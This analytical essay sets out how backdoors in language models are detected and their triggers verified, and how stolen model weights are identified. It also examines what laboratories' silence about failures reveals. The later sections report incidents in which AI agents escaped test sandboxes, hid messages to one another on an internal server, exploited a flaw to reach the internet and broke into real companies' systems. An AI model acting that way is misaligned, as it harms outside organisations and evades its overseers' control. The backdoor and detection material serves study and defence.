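Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, uses the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. When given only the markers that normally open a conversation, a backdoored model often produces fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests them for other signs of a real trigger, which tends to take up most of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. An expert with the weights can therefore sometimes recover a little of what an auditor with the training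 data would have seen.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 96%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 25%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, and it cannot examine a model whose weights are private.

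False alarms matter less here than in most audits, because the scanner returns a list of possible triggers that people can test. If it examined 10,000 models and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, someone would have about 500 lists to check, but could dismiss most of them by typing in the suggested phrases and seeing how the model responds.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives clues about a backdoor's trigger but doesn't find the trigger itself. On a copy of the sleeper agent, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request. For that model, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. Someone reading either result would have a good idea where to look next, but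 no proof of a backdoor.

Some tools instead monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites monitors that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. Reese and colleagues trained similar monitors on known triggers. They scored 0.998 when the planted response had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A monitor can also miss a trigger if it measures the wrong thing. In Gaperon, simple tests of which language the model is processing still indicate English through most of the later layers, even though the model is about to write French. None of these monitors can show whether a model that is behaving normally has a backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger.

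Hints make detection much easier. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar image classifiers, one clean and one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team tried to identify the bad one. With hints, methods that searched for inputs on which a model fails identified it every time. Other methods gave mixed results, and few of the image techniques carried over to language models, where effective audits needed some hint about the behaviour. Even without hints, the task was easier than a real audit because the second team knew that exactly one model in each pair was bad.

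### Crowds that search

The crowds and markets discussed earlier combine what people believe, but a contest to find a trigger needs only one person to succeed. If each of 100 people has an independent 3% chance of finding a trigger, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. In a vote among the same people, the few who found it would be outvoted by the roughly 97 who didn't. The contest also doesn't need the surprisingly popular rule, or any other way of spotting a well-informed minority, because anyone can run the winning input and see whether it works.

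Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew which harmful texts each model would produce and had to find the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one set of attempts. On a measure of how closely proposed triggers matched the real ones, random guesses scored 0.14 because of accidental overlaps in wording. The best attempts scored about 0.17, and three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131, worse than guessing.

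Participants in the challenge were much better at finding inputs that produced the harmful text than at finding the triggers the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that unintended triggers are difficult to distinguish from planted ones. Some contests accept either kind. The core measure at a 2024 contest was how often a proposed trigger produced the harmful output, and the team from VIPL, a Chinese research group, won on that measure by 12.1%. A high score shows that a model is easy to exploit, but not that anyone found its backdoor.

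Jane Street, a trading firm, set a harder puzzle in February 2026. It gave entrants the weights of three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, along with a service for querying them and a small warm-up model. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers had apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours on the backdoors. About 100 people entered.

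| Model | Trigger | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | 0 |

If each entrant had also had an independent 3% chance of finding the backdoor in each of the last two models, the chance that everyone missed both would have been about 1 in 440. Either those backdoors were harder to find or the entrants shared a blind spot. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, advantages that an outsider examining a commercial model would lack.

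### When is a trigger verified?

One entrant announced in March that he had found all three triggers. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) described more than 5,000 recorded tests, an analysis of the weights and a panel of five AI advisers. His proposed trigger for Model 1 was a line giving the date as October 2025. The model refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times unless that line was present. Other months and years had no effect. A reader congratulated him on having "completely solved the challenge".

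On May 12, after Jane Street released the answers, Kruger added, "I was wrong, on all three." The models had only been following cues in his prompts, as heavily trained chat models often do. His analysis of Model 1's weights had turned up many dots and Os, the pieces of the real trigger, but he had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more promising.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, came close to the same mistake. A line giving the year as 2025 made Model 1 write a login program with unprotected passwords, and a line giving 2026 did not. That looks like a backdoor with a date for a trigger, until one learns that "Hello." had the same effect as 2025. His best candidate for Model 2 failed when he tried it on Model 1 and it worked there too.

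Changing the prompt slightly is not enough of a check, because Kruger's date passed that test. A better check is to compare the suspect model with a clean copy of the same model. If the input repeatedly changes the suspect model's behaviour but not the clean copy's, the difference must come from whatever somebody did to the suspect model. This comparison may not be possible for Gaperon, because its backdoor dates from the original training and there may be no earlier clean version.

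One verified trigger is enough to prove that a model has a backdoor, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the demonstration. A failed search doesn't prove that a model has none. A hundred people, many of them with the full weights, failed on Jane Street's last two models, and both had backdoors. If searches of that kind find one backdoor in three, a failed search lowers a 5% probability of a backdoor only to 3.4%. Even the right trigger can fail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the released Gaperon models did not respond reliably to known triggers in early tests. The researchers suspected that the models had seen too few examples of the triggers in training.

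Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Without a clean copy for comparison, a natural weakness might pass every test above. The person who planted a backdoor can remove that doubt, and one contest arranged for this in advance. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered seven small models, one of which had an undeclared trigger. Before it began, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment, a code that would later let them prove they had not changed the answer. They also said that every published scanner they could run had missed the backdoor, and that a couple had rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers built the puzzle themselves, so their claims about the scanners deserve some caution.

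Someone writing a forecasting question about a backdoor should decide which fact they want to know. "Will anyone publish an input that makes this model leak passwords, and that fails on the earlier version?" has a checkable answer, but it is about whether someone discloses a backdoor, and it would settle "no" for Jane Street's last two models. Settling "Did someone plant a backdoor?" may require a confession.

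### How common are backdoors?

For a forecaster, the missing base rate is probably a bigger obstacle than any scanner's error rates. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the conclusions of the TrojAI report estimates what share of deployed models have backdoors. The contests and scanner tests can't be used to estimate it either, because their organisers decided how many models to tamper with. Gaperon is a released model with a backdoor, but its makers planted the backdoor for research and disclosed it.

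Counts of "malicious models" may not measure backdoors in model weights, which involve no malicious code. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news story about 100 such models on Hugging Face, but those models ran malicious code. Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware, which conventional security software can look for in a model's files.

A large scan of public models would at least put an upper limit on how many have backdoors. Suppose someone ran Microsoft's scanner on a random sample of 10,000 models and every alarm turned out to be false. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors that produce a fixed response, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.034% of public models have such a backdoor. The limit would not apply to backdoors with more varied effects, or to backdoors made by an attacker who had tried the scanner first. It would also not cover the leading closed models,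 because only the laboratories that hold their weights could scan them.

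## Can anyone tell whether a model's weights were stolen?

News reports use the word "theft" for three different things. An intruder or a dishonest employee may copy a model's weights and keep them. Someone who holds the weights, perhaps with permission, may leak them to the public. Or a rival may imitate the model without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

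Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* is about distillation, and reports that three Chinese firms appeared to be distilling Anthropic's Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic had records of these exchanges because they all passed through its service. Someone who copies a file of weights may leave much less evidence.

| What happened | What the other party has | Where the traces are | Can a comparison of weights reveal it? |
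|---|---|---|---|
| Secret copying | The exact weights | Access logs, outgoing traffic | Only if the copy comes to light |
| Leak | The exact weights | In public | Yes |
| Distillation | An imitation | Customer accounts and queries | No |

A laboratory may not know that its model's weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place. Staff have to notice an odd entry in the access logs or too much data leaving the network. Large weights make this easier. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fills a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection and should stand out to anyone monitoring traffic. But a thief who spread the transfer over 90 days would need only about one megabit per second, less than many video calls use. An employee who carried the weights out on a disk would create no outgoing traffic.

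Governments may also learn of a theft from spies who find the stolen file on the thief's network. Announcing the discovery could reveal how they made it, so a government may know about a theft and say nothing. Outsiders have neither logs nor spies, so they can only wait for a suspiciously similar model to appear, which won't happen if the thief runs the stolen model only in private.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

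Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which standard monitoring often doesn't cover.

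The victim organisation was the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of the investigations and learned of it from someone else in the other 48%.

The espionage figure is the closer comparison for stolen weights, but it probably understates the delay, because Mandiant can only measure intrusions that someone eventually notices. If spies copied 100 models and the laboratories noticed 40 of the thefts, after a median of 122 days, the published figure would be 122 days even though 60 thefts were still unnoticed. The overall median of 14 days is even less suitable, because it includes extortionists, who have to announce themselves to get paid. A weight thief also has no need to stay, and someone who leaves after an hour gives the laboratory less to notice than someone who stays for four months.

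On the other hand, a laboratory may guard its weights much more closely than an ordinary company guards its email.

Detecting an intruder doesn't always answer the question either. Kutscher reports that intruders using one kind of malware, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. A laboratory in that position would know that someone had been inside, but would have no record of the first 310 days. It could honestly say that it had found no evidence of stolen weights. (In the formula for disclosure questions, this lowers *d*, the chance that a real theft comes out.)

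### How a provenance test works

If a suspicious model appears, a provenance test can check whether it was derived from another model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for examiners who have both models' weights.

The first step is to choose a statistic that unrelated models should not share. Zhu and colleagues use the order of the small computing units inside each layer. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change any of the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so the seventh unit in one model has no particular relation to the seventh unit in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) alters the units but doesn't reorder them. The test therefore pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and measures how well the two orders agree.

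The second step is to work out how often such agreement arises by chance. For unrelated models, every order is equally likely. Three units can stand in six orders, so they would agree perfectly one time in six. For ten units the chance is one in 3,628,800, and real layers have thousands. With other measures of similarity, the examiner can shuffle one model's units many times and count the shuffled versions that resemble the second model at least as closely as the real one does:

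p-value = (1 + shuffled versions at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the models are unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories. If a laboratory compared its model with that many unrelated models and treated any p-value below 0.001 as a match, it would wrongly flag about 2,900 of them.

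Tests on weights usually give far smaller p-values than that. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test worked even on a model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens. It did not flag two models as related when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starting points.

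A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but the match may still have an innocent explanation. The suspect model's developer may have had a licence, or both models may descend from a third. The test also doesn't show which model was copied from the other. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) say in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that their method, MDIR, struggles to reconstruct family trees of models.

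### Error rates when both sets of weights are available

Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with four other methods on a public benchmark. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related.

| Method | What it compares | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the models' gradients respond to altered inputs | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 63.4% |
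| HuRef | Directions of the weights | 94.3% |
| PDF | How the spread of the attention weights varies by layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Alignment of weight matrices, starting with the vocabulary | 100% |

A false alarm rate of 1% is acceptable for checking one suspect model but not for searching many. If one model in 1,000 were a copy, only about 9% of the models flagged would be copies, even if the method caught every copy.

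*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public scanner designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. The scanner labels middling scores "suggestive, not conclusive", and next to each result it shows the range of scores that unrelated models get. In a test on 15 real models, it found all 13 documented parents and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. If we treat the comparisons as independent, those results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 75% and a false alarm rate as high as 3.4%.

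A thief can try to disguise the copy. Shuffling the units doesn't hurt the model's performance, and it defeats Zhu and colleagues' first test. Their second test compares two sets of connections that have to be shuffled together, so shuffling doesn't hide the copy. It still detected copies after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch, but its p-values lack the first test's mathematical guarantee. Adding noise to the weights is a poor disguise. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights, two models scored little better than guessing on a general-knowledge exam, while MDIR's similarity score stayed above 0.99 out of 1.

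None of these methods detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random numbers, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count it as independent.

### When the suspect's weights are private

A company that had stolen a model would be more likely to sell access to it than to publish the weights, so an examiner could only ask the model questions.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its alleged parent and several control models, and counts how often the suspect's next word matches each of the others'. Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 450 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400. If the suspect were no closer to the parent than to that control, a gap that large would arise by chance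 about 1% of the time. Across more than 600 models, the test caught 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived.

This p-value supports a weaker claim than Zhu and colleagues' does. It shows only that the suspect resembles the alleged parent more than it resembles the controls, which can happen for other reasons. Two medical models trained on the same textbooks may often agree, and will look related if the controls are general-purpose models. A distilled model might also resemble its teacher closely enough to test positive.

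The owner of the original can do better by using its private record of the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. If a laboratory shuffled its data before training, a model derived from its own will tend to assign higher probabilities to the later examples, while an unrelated model will not. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or smaller in all but six cases. An outside expert won't have the training order, and the test works best when the suspect's service reveals the probabilities of words.

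*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models more cheaply, by asking them for a random number between 1 and 100. Language models pick some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model. Bruckner sent ten such requests in four languages to 165 models, at a total cost of $34.44. At the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, both were 7.3%. A laboratory that checked 100 services, one of which was secretly running its model, should therefore expect about seven false matches. Further training changes the answers, and the method assigned models to the right family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for guessing.

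It is easier to identify the family a model comes from than the exact model whose weights it started from. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a test on five models that started from other developers' published weights and then learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The correct starting model was among the top two of 33 candidates every time, but came first only once.

### Two accusations

On July 4, 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), introduced the method listed as PDF in the table above. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs of models. Huawei's laboratory answered the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab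 denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The laboratory also said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder reports that the group's analysis was later deleted from GitHub.

The paper called Pangu an outlier but did not calculate how often unrelated models reach 0.927. The method was later tested on a benchmark. If its error rates there applied to this case, someone who had given the accusation a 5% chance of being true should raise that to 84%. But the benchmark may not have included unrelated models as similar as these two, and the accusers chose which pair to publicise. Huawei's denial changes the odds very little, because we would expect a denial whether or not the accusation was true. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of unclear origin.

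A South Korean dispute ended within three days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He cited a 96.8% similarity between certain scaling weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models built from scratch. Its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, replied that scaling weights would look similar in any two models and made up only about 0.0004% of the model. On January 2 he presented the full training record at a public session streamed on YouTube. Ko apologised the next day, saying he had thought it right to alert the public before checking further.

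Ko mistakenly skipped the second step of the test. He had used cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers if the numbers within each list are close together. The list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises while (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls by the same amount, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* retracts the claim for this reason. An unrelated Microsoft model also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. After Sionic AI subtracted each list's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for a model that was derived from GLM.

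Upstage could support its denial because it had kept its training records and was willing to show them. Huawei could in principle do the same.

### Leaks and break-ins that came to light

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and other users suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that a customer's employee had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

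Zhu and colleagues later tested miqu against Llama 2-70B and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could handle. Two unrelated models had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test confirms miqu's connection with Llama 2, but only a comparison with Mistral's own weights could have shown that miqu was Mistral's.

| Case | What got out | Who found out first, apart from those responsible |
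|---|---|---|
| Llama, March 2023 | Full weights | Forum readers |
| miqu, January 2024 | Weights of an old Mistral model | Hugging Face users |
| Llama3-V, June 2024 | A public model, copied without credit | A user, who told the original's developers |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Details of an unannounced model | Journalists at Fortune |
| OpenAI's Codex, 2026 | Brief use of unreleased models | Customers |
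| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal data, in an attack by OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face |

Only the first two cases were leaks of private weights. Llama3-V's developers had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, whose weights were already public. According to Zhang and Goldstein, they were found out because their copy could read the same rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes the next two cases. Anthropic left details of Mythos in a public database and later exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI accidentally showed some customers a menu of unreleased models, which let them use the models but not copy them.

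In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents were looking for information that would help them on a test, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Hugging Face analysed the evidence on its own machines. Its co-founder Clément Delangue said in a post quoted by DW that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacking agent was so sophisticated.

In both leaks of weights, the public found out because the leaker published the files. A spy who copied the same files and kept them private would not appear in the table, so we can't use it to estimate how common secret copying is or how often laboratories catch it.

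### Vulnerable laboratories

Because so few cases are known, people often rely on judgments of how easily a theft could happen. The best-known are in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and judged which were feasible for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They concluded that no laboratory could yet withstand a determined operation by those states, and that becoming able to would probably take years and government help.

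These are judgments about what would happen if someone tried:

P(theft) = P(a capable attacker tries) × P(the attempt succeeds)

RAND's work is about the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a state's attempt would succeed 90% of the time, a 5% chance that a state has tried gives a 4.5% chance of a theft, and a 60% chance gives 54%. Security experts may know very little about a foreign government's priorities. That government might settle for distillation, which is cheaper and less risky.

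A finding that a particular laboratory is vulnerable is even weaker evidence that its weights were stolen. Suppose experts would call 90% of robbed laboratories vulnerable, and 85% of the others. If they call a laboratory vulnerable, that raises a 10% chance of theft to only 10.5%. If a laboratory hires people to try to steal its weights and they succeed, that proves their method works, but not that anyone else has used it. An unexplained transfer from the server that holds the weights would be much stronger evidence of theft, but usually only the laboratory can look for one.

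## What does a laboratory's silence about failures show?

A laboratory that reports no serious failures may not have had any, so its silence is some evidence of a clean record. Suppose that 20 of 100 comparable laboratories have seen a serious failure, and that 40% of such failures would be public by now. Eight laboratories have published a failure and 92 are silent, including 12 that are hiding one or don't know about it. The chance that a silent laboratory had a failure is therefore 12 in 92, or 13%. In general:

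P(failure | silence) = P(failure) × (1 − *d*) / [1 − P(failure) × *d*]

As with disclosure questions, *d* is the chance that a real failure becomes public. Silence lowers the probability of a failure from 20% to 18% if *d* is 10%, and to 2.4% if *d* is 90%. Outsiders can seldom measure *d*, but economists have argued that it should be close to 100% even if no law requires disclosure.

### When silence comes to mean the worst

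Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than their customers. Imagine five laboratories each ran the same 100 safety tests, and their models failed 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 of them. Readers know these five results but not which laboratory got which. Each laboratory can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and it wants readers to think its model failed as few tests as possible.

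| Results still unpublished | What readers assume about a silent laboratory | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 failures | The laboratories with 0 and 10 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 failures | The laboratory with 20 |
| 30, 40 | 35 failures | The laboratory with 30 |
| 40 | 40 failures | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. Each laboratory that publishes makes the silent ones look worse, until only the worst is still silent and everyone can work out its result. Readers who foresee this can assume from the start that a silent laboratory has 40 failures.

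### Why laboratories can stay silent anyway

A laboratory may be silent because it never ran the tests, a possibility Ronald Dye added to the theory in 1985. Suppose each laboratory has a 50% chance of never having run the tests, and one that didn't run them cannot prove it. The laboratories with 30 and 40 failures can now stay silent and be mistaken for laboratories that didn't test. Readers who reason correctly will assume that a silent laboratory's model would fail about 24 tests, which is fewer than either of those two laboratories found. If only 10% of laboratories had skipped the tests, readers would assume 33 failures, and only the laboratory with 40 would still gain by staying silent.

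Publishing can also harm a laboratory by helping competitors, inviting lawsuits or showing attackers where a system is weak. If that harm were equivalent to eight extra failures, the laboratory with 30 failures would do better to stay silent and let readers assume 35 than to publish and suffer the equivalent of 38.

Unravelling also requires suspicious readers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. In the example above, readers who always assumed that a silent laboratory had an average record would think the laboratories with 30 and 40 failures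 had only 20 each.

An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". That may be harder with AI laboratories than in an experiment, where the receiver can learn what the sender withheld and try again a minute later. Readers of safety reports may wait years to learn what a laboratory withheld, or never find out.

The theory also depends on its ban on lying. A laboratory can prove that it had a failure by publishing the transcript, but its claim to have had none cannot be verified unless someone else checks how hard the laboratory looked for failures.

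### Months of not looking

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was silent about its models attacking real companies because it didn't know they had. After OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

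In six of the runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model took several hundred rows of data from a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour. Anthropic began its search on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day and published them on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

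Before the search, Anthropic had generally used automated reviews of only a sample of test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such a sample could easily miss six runs. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have a 6% chance. Even if the sample included one, somebody would still have to recognise what had happened.

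Even the July search was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this incident on September 9 and described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

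That announcement is more informative than Anthropic's silence in June. If the company had a 10% chance of finding a serious incident at that time, its silence would have lowered the probability of one only from 20% to 18%. If the wide search had a 90% chance of finding any further incident, and Anthropic would certainly have published it, the probability of one falls from 20% to 2.4%. The 90% is a guess. The search found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when the search began.

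In another case, Anthropic would have had trouble finding a failure even if it had looked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure from the company's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so an empty log from those months is no evidence that nobody misused the models. Anthropic could still search the raw transcripts.

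### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

OpenAI's case is different, because some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May on Artifactory, an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By May 26 they had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

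On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

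OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at that point how significant the message board was. It acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

"The laboratory knew" can therefore be partly true. For a laboratory to make its own failure public, someone has to notice it, recognise that it is serious and tell the leadership, and the leadership has to publish it. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance, *d* is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which is almost exactly the figure from the opening example, even if no one in the laboratory is especially secretive.

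The final piece of evidence in OpenAI's investigation came from Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the stored credentials to the break-in.

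| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered real systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| Three Claude models entered three organisations' systems | April onward | Anthropic, in July | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet from training runs | May | OpenAI staff, in May | Later, in OpenAI's technical report |
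| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of a UK government test | July | UK AI Security Institute | August 4 |

In the last of these cases, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute published its findings itself. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on the same day that two more of its models had escaped from tests.

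Something like unravelling may have happened that summer. Once OpenAI had published a worse incident, Anthropic could publish its own and compare favourably. It pointed out that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw. It also described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, when the UK case was also public, Anthropic said the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well, so even a true first disclosure can leave out some of the bad news.

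Some members of Congress also asked for more information. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they criticised Anthropic's "unwillingness" to provide it and the three months that the April incident had gone undetected. Declining to answer a direct question is usually stronger evidence of bad news than unprompted silence, which may only mean that nobody asked. But a laboratory can have innocent reasons to refuse. Anthropic had said that it was withholding most of the transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

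### How failures get out

The same failure may have several routes to the public, each with its own gaps.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models | Test results for a model about to be released | Models that are never released, and anything the laboratory leaves out |
| Reports required by law | Serious harm and some dangerous behaviour | Failures below the legal threshold, and ones the laboratory hasn't discovered |
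| Staff | Anything they see at work | Secrets they are afraid to reveal or don't recognise as important |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever they have access to | Evidence they never see or cannot publish |
| Victims | Attacks on their own systems | Attacks they don't notice |

A system card might never have revealed OpenAI's case, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype the company never meant to release. Outside testing used to have a similar limit. OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the arrangement covered only models it planned to release.

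Staff can examine more, and they can also report dangers to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this protection does not extend to companies that carry out evaluations. An evaluator that goes to the authorities without permission could therefore lose the laboratory as a client and have no remedy under that law.

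### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover or will soon cover the leading laboratories.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | The state |
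| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 counts only severe events as incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists catastrophic harm and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Catastrophic harm means at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a laboratory that discovers someone has secretly copied its weights may not have to report it. By contrast, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's law gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including the copying of a model's weights.

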